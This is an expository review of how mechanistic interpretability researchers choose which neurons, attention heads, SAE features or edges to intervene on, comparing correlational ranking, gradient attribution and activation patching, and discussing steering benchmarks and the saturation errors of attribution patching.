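# How the choice of intervention targets shapes interpretability conclusions

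## Interventions, components and the step of choosing a target

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. In its typical experiment, called an intervention, a researcher changes one part of the network while it processes a text, lets the rest run as usual, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, that part played some role in the behaviour.

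*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such research into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. Before researchers can check a proposal, they have to decide which parts to look at. A language model has hundreds, millions or billions of parts, depending on how finely it is divided, and a researcher can study only a handful closely. Researchers usually choose that handful by computing a score for every part, and the choice of score affects what the later experiment can establish.

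### The parts of a language model

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the design behind present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a given token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work as two additions:

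x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts, and it makes sense to ask what would happen if one contribution were different. The model uses the final stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

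An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A neuron is part of the feedforward block (or MLP), which processes each position separately. The block multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a non-linear function, which produces a list of numbers, each the activation of one neuron. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, which the block scales by the activation and adds to the stream.

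Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture already defines them, but they often don't correspond to single concepts. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons.

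Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover those directions. An SAE is a separate small network that takes an activation vector x from the model, computes a much longer list of numbers a, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of a as the weights. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of a:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and the penalty keeps most entries of a at zero for any given text. Each learned direction is an SAE feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list a typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model's vector has dimensions. x̂ never matches the original vector perfectly, so an intervention on an SAE feature acts on an approximation of the model's activations.

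A component can be a neuron, an attention head, an SAE feature, or an edge, which is a connection that carries one part's output into another part's input. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular task.

### Two tasks and how to score them

Much of the evidence on choosing targets comes from two small tasks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops before the receiver's name. The right continuation is the name that occurs only once. The second task, Greater-Than, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. A sentence gives the year something began and stops after the first two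 digits of the year it ended, so a sensible continuation must be greater than the last two digits of the starting year.

Experimenters run both tasks on pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt changes the fact the answer depends on. The IOI pair here is the one Nanda uses in *Attribution Patching*.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Usual measure |
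|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | total probability of endings above 32 minus total probability of the rest |

The starting year 01 is a good choice for the corrupted Greater-Than prompt because a component that raises the probability of years after the starting year will raise the probability of nearly every year on that prompt, including those between 01 and 32 that would be wrong for the clean sentence.

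Papers in this literature often use three measures besides the probability difference in the table. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer. It is easy to understand but coarse, because it changes only when one token overtakes another. The log-probability of the right answer reflects smaller changes, but it also rises when a component only makes the model more likely to produce names in general. The logit difference compares the right answer with one wrong answer, so anything that raises both logits equally doesn't affect it. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

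These measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small on IOI. The prompts were not identical, but part of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, since "Mary" can be more probable than "John" but less probable than "the".

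### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its activation to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results noisy. They instead replaced activations with an average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps whatever the component contributes to every sentence of that form and removes the information about which name was repeated. A third option is to insert the component's value from one other input.

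That last option leads to activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. For the IOI pair, the runs are as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where John gives the bag, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where Mary gives the bag, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
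3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in step 1. Everything after that component recomputes from the altered value. Record the logit difference once more.

The intervention effect is the change in the measure from step 2 to step 3. Zhang and Nanda divide this change by the gap in the measure between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −1.5, the head's effect is 0.25.

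Patching is more precise than plain removal. Both prompts are in English, mention John and Mary, and call for a name, so the patch carries over only what differs between them. But as Nanda notes, comparing them can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs. The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and which measure they use.

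Patching can also go in the other direction, with corrupted activations inserted into the clean run. This tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the component's clean activation, whereas inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to restore the answer. If two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, clean-into-corrupted patching makes each look important and the reverse makes each look dispensable. Path patching is a narrower version for edges that replaces the value sent along one chosen connection and leaves the component's other outputs unchanged.

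Steering has a more practical aim, to change what the model writes. The researcher either adds a direction v to the residual stream x, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength, or multiplies the activation of a chosen neuron or SAE feature. The direction may be an SAE feature or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. These operations overlap with ablation and patching, and people often treat successful steering as evidence about what the component does. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the researcher found the component.

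### Choosing a target and testing it

A study that intervenes on selected components has two stages. The researcher first chooses the targets, and then changes them and measures the effect. The candidate pool is the set of components the researcher could have chosen, and the selection rule is the score and cut-off used to choose targets from that pool.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) kept the stages well apart in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which re-examined the claim that a few neurons in a language model track and influence its false answers. Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers of 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 candidates in total. They chose targets by having the model answer each question ten times, keeping the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and training a classifier to distinguish the two groups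 by the neurons' activity. A penalty during training pushed most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. On one set of trivia questions, nine neurons kept a non-zero weight and became the targets. They then multiplied the targets' activations by 0, 1 or 2 on 500 separate questions and compared the outcome with that of random neurons from the same layers. The selection step, which was purely observational, had therefore excluded more than 99.99 per cent of the candidates before any intervention.

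Testing every component is practical only when there are few of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each in turn takes 144 runs per prompt pair. Hanna and colleagues did this kind of sweep for Greater-Than, over the 144 heads and the 12 feedforward blocks. But the same model has 36,864 feedforward neurons, and larger models have far more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count about 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. The figure is so high because a neuron counts separately at every token position, as one may want to change it at one word but not at another. If each node needs its own run, then at a thousand runs per second, a generous rate for a model of that size, one prompt pair would take a month, and a serious study averages over many pairs.

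Besides taking a lot of compute, testing components one at a time can miss those that back each other up, because changing only one of them shows little. Testing combinations would help, but even 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers need some kind of shortlist even in small models.

Researchers mostly draw up the shortlist in one of four ways:

- Correlation ranking scores a component by how closely its activation goes with the behaviour, for instance by its average difference between two sets of prompts, or by its weight in a classifier like the one Cavus and colleagues trained.
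- Gradient attribution scores it by how sensitive the output measure is to a very small change in its activation, often multiplied by the activation itself.
- Attribution patching multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, which gives an estimate of the activation patching effect for all components at once.
- An activation patching search really does patch every candidate, one after another, and keeps those with the largest measured effects.

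Attribution patching can greatly reduce computation because it needs only two forward runs and one backward run (the pass that computes gradients) per prompt pair, however large the pool. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies it to edges, which far outnumber the parts they connect. Many studies combine procedures. Kramár and colleagues, for example, rank all nodes by attribution patching and then run activation patching on them in order, starting with the highest-ranked.

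Any of these procedures can miss a component with a large true effect by ranking it too low for anybody to test. Nanda, who recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses, not confirming them, regards such misses as more serious than false positives. The follow-up intervention will expose a useless component that was ranked too high, but nobody tests an important one that was ranked too low, so the published circuit omits it.

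The way a target is chosen also affects what a test of it can show. A component that ranks first among 348,160 is not typical, and its score reflects luck as well as its real role. This matters more when the score used for selection is closer to the test. Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models have access to the causes of their own answers in *What Would Falsify It?*, and adopted the rule that the outcome of an intervention may never decide where to intervene. Under this rule, trying every layer and reporting the one where the intervention works is a search, not yet a test. Correlation ranking partly avoids the problem because it picks targets without intervening, though its choices can still reflect accidents of the prompts. In an activation patching search, the score and the test are the same measurement, so if the prompts are also the same, the test can only repeat the search result.

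## Choosing by what activates a component or by what it does to the output

A researcher can rank components by correlation using only some labelled texts and a record of the model's activations on them. This takes little enough compute to cover hundreds of thousands of components, because it doesn't require working out how the output depends on each one. The other ways of drawing up a shortlist all measure or estimate that dependence.

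Correlational scores come in several forms. One is a component's weight in a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, like the one Cavus and colleagues trained to find hallucination neurons. Another is an activation contrast, the difference between two sets of texts in a component's average activation or in how often it is active. Information gain measures how much knowing a component's activation reduces uncertainty about a property of the text. For SAE features, researchers or a language model often read the top-activating text, the passages on which a feature is most active, and write a label such as "hair". The researchers then choose the feature whose label fits the concept they want.

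Researchers who select components by effect rank them by how much altering each one changes the output. An activation patching search does this thoroughly, while versions that take less compute alter each component once, on a single prompt.

### Information that the network carries but does not use

Suppose two neurons, a and b, are both 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and that later layers compute the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as

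4a + 0b − 2

Neurons a and b each predict the subject's number perfectly, so every correlational score ranks them equally. But setting a to zero in a plural sentence lowers the logit difference by 4, while setting b to zero doesn't change it. If a is slightly noisier than b, the correlational scores rank b first, even though it has no effect.

Real networks can easily contain neurons like b. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers to all later ones, so a probe can often read a property in many places, but each later component responds only to certain directions in the stream. The network may also use the property at another word or for another task, or a component may respond to something that merely tends to accompany the property in the researcher's texts. The opposite error is also possible, because a component that is equally active on every text can't distinguish the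 labels and so gets a correlational score of zero, even if the model fails without it.

For SAE features the gap can be very large. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the measured effects of steering with association coefficients, for the directions with the largest coefficients. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the steering effect. In four sets of comparisons, the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs in 50, 43, 21 and 40 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. An attribution score, which estimates the effect of a change instead of an association, had the right sign in all 380 pairs and was typically within about 0.1 per cent of the measured value. Directions with extreme coefficients probably show the mismatch at its worst, but a researcher who ranks by coefficient would pick them.

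### Neuron rankings for probing and for intervening

The problem is older than SAEs. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied multilingual BERT, an earlier Google model that represents each word in a layer by 768 numbers. They called each of these numbers a neuron and ranked them by relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Their tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, with three rankings:

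- Linear trains a linear classifier and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, and repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves a classifier built on that assumption.
- Probeless uses no classifier. It averages the word vectors for each value of the attribute and ranks neurons by the absolute difference between the averages.

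Earlier studies judged a neuron ranking by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it, using only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov paired rankings with different classifiers and found that this accuracy depended partly on the classifier. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better with random neurons, or even the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked neurons. When they held the classifier fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the Linear ranking was best for large ones. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

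To change an attribute, say from present to past tense, they then shifted the top-ranked neurons of a word's vector along the difference between the two averages and checked which word the model predicted. The intervention succeeded if the predicted word kept the dictionary form but changed the attribute, as when "makes" became "made". In their full results for multilingual BERT, which cover 24 combinations in English, Spanish and French, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19, Linear in five and Gaussian in none. For Spanish gender in layer 12, Probeless reached 35 per cent by changing 60 neurons, Linear 26 per cent with 130, and Gaussian 16 per cent with 110.

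This is weaker evidence for Probeless than it looks, because the intervention moves each neuron by the difference between the class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. The intervention therefore changes Probeless's top neurons the most. Linear may share some of this advantage, since its chosen neurons overlapped more with Probeless's than Gaussian's did. Setting neurons to zero would not have favoured any ranking in this way, but it didn't separate the rankings. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 neurons could be set to zero without affecting the predictions. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, Linear did about as well as Probeless.

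So the experiment shows that the best ranking for reading out an attribute can be a poor one for changing it, but it doesn't settle which neurons the model uses most. Probeless is also a correlational score, so correlation can find neurons that matter, but a probe's accuracy is not a good guide to whether correlation has found them.

### Information gain and ablation compared

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain et al., 2026) made a more direct comparison in five recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a short record with a website's domain name and its IP address (the number that identifies it on the internet), then asked for one of the two. The researchers used ablation and several checks to narrow each model's attention heads down to between one and nine. They then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' output vectors,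 which they too call neurons, in two ways.

The causal score is the average loss in log-probability of the right answer when neuron j is set to zero:

effect(j) = average of [log p(answer) − log p(answer with neuron j at 0)]

The correlational score is information gain. It sorts prompts into eight bins by the neuron's activation, and measures how much the bin says about whether the prompt is a question about a network record or an arithmetic question with no record:

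IG(j) = H(Y) − Σ P(bin) · H(Y given the bin)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y is the kind of prompt. With equal numbers of both kinds, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a neuron whose bins separate the two kinds perfectly scores 1, and a neuron unrelated to the difference scores about 0. The formula doesn't include the model's answer.

| Model | Heads left to choose from | Top neuron under the two scores |
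|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | same head, different neuron |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | different heads |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | same head, different neuron |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | same head, different neuron |

The scores selected the same neuron in only one of the five models. Their agreement on the head is less informative than it seems, because Qwen3-8B had only one head left to choose from and Gemma-4-E2B had only two.

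The disagreements are also hard to interpret. In a separate test, Kadir and colleagues replaced the final-position outputs of all the chosen heads with outputs from a prompt with a different question. In the three models where the scores agreed on the head but not the neuron, the resulting drop in the right answer's probability rounded to 0.000, and the models remained nearly certain of the answer. Zeroing one neuron at every position is a different intervention, but its effects in these models were probably also tiny. If so, the neuron rankings may reflect noise. Only two models showed a clearly measurable effect, and the scores agree in one and disagree in the other. Each result also comes from a single run.

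A neuron chosen for its effect on the output can also be a poor detector. Kadir and colleagues used the neuron with the largest effect in each model to detect network questions, and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. On data similar to the search data, the AUC was at least 0.969 in four models but only 0.665 in Qwen3-8B. On records from an independent source, it ranged from 0.285 to 0.866 and was below 0.5, the level of random guessing, in three models. Detectors built on the whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above.

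### Why SAE features looked poor for steering

Researchers usually label SAE features by their top-activating text, and then try to steer with them as if the label also described their effect. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, put this to the test against other methods. The model follows an ordinary instruction while the method tries to bring in some concept. A language model acting as judge gives the text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The final score is the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0:

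score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

When Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a concept, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive. The difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but as a steering direction it scored only 0.322 in layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B and 0.158 in layer 31. ReFT-r1, their method for learning a direction from labelled examples, scored 0.630 and 0.401 in the same layers.

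Choosing SAE features by a better activation test didn't help. The standard SAE method scored 0.191 in layer 20 and 0.140 in layer 31. A variant that used labelled examples to find the features whose activations best identified each concept scored 0.186 and 0.143.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the choice of features was at fault. They distinguished input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. To tell them apart, they first used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, as if the direction were the final residual stream. This gives every token a score, and they used the list ℓ of the top 20 tokens to represent the feature's meaning.

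The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on the list. T is the set of these tokens, one from each of 20 to 100 sentences:

S_in = |{t in T : t in ℓ}| / |T|

The output score comes from an intervention on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The researcher amplifies the feature strongly, finds the token from ℓ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and notes its rank r and probability p. With |V| as the size of the vocabulary:

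P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

If amplifying a feature raises the probability that "hair" follows a given prompt from almost zero to 0.8, the feature's output score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone searching top-activating text for a "hair" feature would probably have missed it.

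The same pattern held across the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled from two sizes of Gemma 2. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. When only features with output scores of at least 0.9 were kept, each generated text contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 words from ℓ, up from about 0.5 or 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain comes from the design, because the output score and the test both use words from the same list, and the neutral prompt was also one of the test's 50 prompts. AxBench is a more independent check because its judge looks for the concept itself.

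### How much the output score improved steering

For AxBench, Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, each made up of a concept and an SAE feature from layer 20 or 31. They chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and scored it on five others. The table compares their results with scores that Wu and colleagues had published. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters.

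| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, replication without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Replication, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Replication, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Replication, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Replication, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
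| ReFT-r1, published score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published score | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, published score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features. This compares their filtered scores with the published ones, and the ratios are 2.9 in layer 20 and 3.4 in layer 31. But their replication scored higher than the published results even before filtering, by a factor of 1.5 in layer 20 and 2.8 in layer 31. It used newly sampled instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they suggest that the instructions and the instability of such judges may explain the difference. Filtering improved the score over their own unfiltered run by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

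The same problem affects the comparison with other methods, whose scores come from the original benchmark and its judge. In layer 31, filtered SAE features scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401. With the new judge and instructions, the unfiltered SAE score was 176 per cent higher than before. An 18 per cent rise for ReFT-r1 would be enough to put it ahead of the filtered features.

There is a further difference in what the averages cover. AxBench ties each concept to a single SAE feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the SAE average. The rival methods' averages still include every concept. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remained, but its scores set a limit. No score can be below zero, so the concepts that were kept can't contribute more than the whole unfiltered total:

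share kept × 0.546 ≤ 0.293

The filter at 0.1 therefore kept at most 54 per cent of the concepts in layer 20 and, by the same reasoning, at most 82 per cent in layer 31. The concepts it kept may be easier, such as concrete words, and ReFT-r1 and LoRA would also do better on these than their overall averages.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. The output score is useful for finding which SAE features can steer, because the features it keeps steer better than the average feature, clearly so in layer 20 and somewhat in layer 31. But someone with a fixed list of concepts gains nothing from dropping the hard ones. If the dropped concepts count as zeros, filtering can't raise the average for the whole list. To show that selection helps such a user, one would have to find a different feature for each dropped concept or score all methods on the concepts that remain.

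A poor steering score may also mean that the label is wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the case where a label taken from top-activating text identifies when a feature is active rather than what it causes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Even when they used only the procedure's interpretability components, they found the chosen features "surprisingly causal" of their labels. This is evidence against dismissing activation-based selection altogether.

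### Later rules for choosing features to steer with

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. Their interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it. Across the SAEs, this score had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298 with the AxBench steering score, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

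They then proposed a selection rule that ignores meaning altogether. Token confidence is the average negative log-probability of the k most likely next tokens, so, despite the name, a lower value means a more confident model:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

The rule amplifies one feature on a neutral prompt and favours the features that change C_k most in either direction. In practice, k is 1. A feature that raises the top token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 changes C_1 by log 0.2 − log 0.8, about −1.39.

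| AxBench steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The middle row gives some independent support for the output score, which improved steering by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. For Gemma-2-9B, where the SAEs were again in layer 20, the factor was 1.8, close to the 1.9 that Arad and colleagues found, though all the scores were about half as high.

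The new rule did better still, but by less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over the output score, while the table shows 41, 37 and 13 per cent, or about 30 on average. Compared with no selection, the average gain was 75 per cent for the output score and 128 per cent for token confidence. Subtracting one from the other gives a number very close to 52.52, but that is a difference in percentage points, measured against the unselected baseline. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried several feature sets for each SAE, some with only one to five features in each direction, and kept whichever steered best. That favours a high result, and such small sets leave out most of the concepts.

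After selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE gained (τ = −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero). So a good description of when features are active is little help in predicting which SAEs will benefit from better selection.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept activation-based ranking and tried to repair it. They compared activations on desired and undesired outputs, ranked features with one of four statistics, and combined the top-ranked features, often a hundred or more, into a steering vector. To check the ranking, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Over 32 draws, some of these mixed sets steered better than the top 100. Some sets would probably do so by luck, so the result shows that the ranking isn't optimal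 but doesn't show that it is bad.

Their explanation is feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several similar directions. One of these may have a high activation score while its near-duplicates rank low, so their method adds the closest neighbours of top-ranked features, giving less similar ones less weight. This improved the success rate in all 24 reported combinations of model, task and statistic, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5.

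The unmodified rankings already worked fairly well. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the simplest ranking, by difference in average activation, raised the success rate for avoiding toxic text from 63 to 81 per cent. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Arad and colleagues that activations have little value for finding good steering features. Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues compared activations on examples of the behaviour they wanted and its opposite, and they combined many features, so a few useless ones did little harm. Arad and colleagues took single features with ready-made labels.

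Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for a way to predict, without running the model, how strongly one must push a feature before it has an effect. They took features associated with refusing harmful requests and found the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, features with many similar directions nearby tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546 over 73 features. The correlation was −0.288 in layer 20 of the 2B model and around −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, there was no relation among the features that responded.

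Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, and that if these also promote refusal, the effects add up. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. If the explanation is right, successful steering is weaker evidence about the chosen feature, because some of the effect comes from its neighbours. The study also doesn't show how well geometry would work for choosing features from scratch, because the features had already been selected by activation contrast and by a minimum effect on the output, and only refusal was tested.

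These rules agree only in part. Both studies that ranked features by effect found that the top-ranked ones steered better than unselected ones, and both studies of neighbours suggest that a single SAE feature is often too small a unit. But no study applied all the rules to the same features, so it is unclear whether the output score, token confidence and geometry would select the same ones. Each of the two effect-based scores also relies on a single neutral prompt, and a feature's rank might change with a different prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the input and sometimes go against the intended direction.

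Computing output scores is already slow, and using more prompts would multiply the time. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds on one GPU to compute a single output score. At that rate, scoring one SAE with 16,384 features takes 27 hours, and scoring one such SAE for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes nearly seven weeks.

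## Gradient estimates of an intervention's effect and the components they miss

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of intervening on each component, which avoids running the model once per component. The estimates are accurate for some kinds of component but poor for others, including the parts of an attention head that determine which positions it attends to.

### The formula and its cost

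Take one component and one pair of prompts. Let a be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its activation in the run that supplies it. Let f(a) be the output measure as a function of this activation alone, with all later layers recomputing as usual. Activation patching measures f(a′) − f(a). A Taylor expansion writes the same quantity as a series:

f(a′) − f(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

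The gradient ∇f(a) is the slope of the measure at the starting point, with one number for each entry of a. H contains the second derivatives, which describe how that slope changes. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

The estimate is exact if f is linear between a and a′. Otherwise, the error depends on how much f curves between them.

The two forward passes supply the activations, and the single backward pass supplies the gradients for all components, because backpropagation computes the gradient at every intermediate activation. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, whatever the number of components. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as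 many.

The same method works for edges, and Syed and colleagues call this edge attribution patching. A head's input is the sum of what earlier components write to the residual stream, so the gradient for any edge into the head is the gradient for the whole input, which the backward pass has already computed. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

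Two other common scores use the same gradient but measure different things. Suppose a component's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient on the clean prompt is (0.5, 3).

| Score | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.0 | sensitivity to a very small change in the steepest direction |
| Gradient times activation | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4 | how far the measure would fall if the component were set to zero |
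| Attribution patching | (0 − 2) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 3 = −1 | the change if the component took its value from the corrupted prompt |

The second entry dominates the first two scores, but it is the same on both prompts, so it plays no part in what the prompt pair isolates. Attribution patching gives zero to any component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. A researcher who ranks components by gradient times activation and then tests the top ones by activation patching is therefore ranking them by the estimated effect of a different intervention from the one being tested.

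Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the size of its average effect over many prompt pairs, but their estimate takes the absolute value of the effect on each pair before averaging. A component that helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half therefore has a true contribution near zero but a high estimate. They accept such false positives because, with imprecise estimates, averaging signed values could make an important component look negligible.

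### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position's score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the head applies to the positions' value vectors.

If only one key changes, the scores of the other positions stay fixed, and the weight on that key is a sigmoid of its score s, measured relative to the others:

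σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose patching the key lowers s from 6 to −2.

- True change in the weight: σ(−2) − σ(6) = 0.1192 − 0.9975 = −0.878
- Slope at the starting point: σ(6) × (1 − σ(6)) = 0.00247
- Linear estimate: −8 × 0.00247 = −0.020

The head's attention to one word falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the gradient estimate of the intervention's effect is about 45 times too small. This kind of error is called saturation.

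The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the starting point. In the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the slope is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.840, only 4 per cent below the true value. But patching in the opposite direction is a different experiment, and it doesn't help when both ends are flat, as when s goes from 6 to −6. On IOI, Kramár and colleagues found that even their improved estimates were notably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

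To see how often saturation hides important components, they patched queries, keys, values and head outputs one by one in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared the components' ranks by true effect with their ranks by estimated effect. One pair of prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. In the largest model, many components with large effects had low estimated ranks, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, the patch changed an attention weight a lot, as expected from saturation.

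Their repair is to compute the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only for what follows. For a query, with w for the clean attention weights and w′ for the weights that the patched query produces, the estimate becomes

estimate = Σ (w′ − w) · ∂f/∂w

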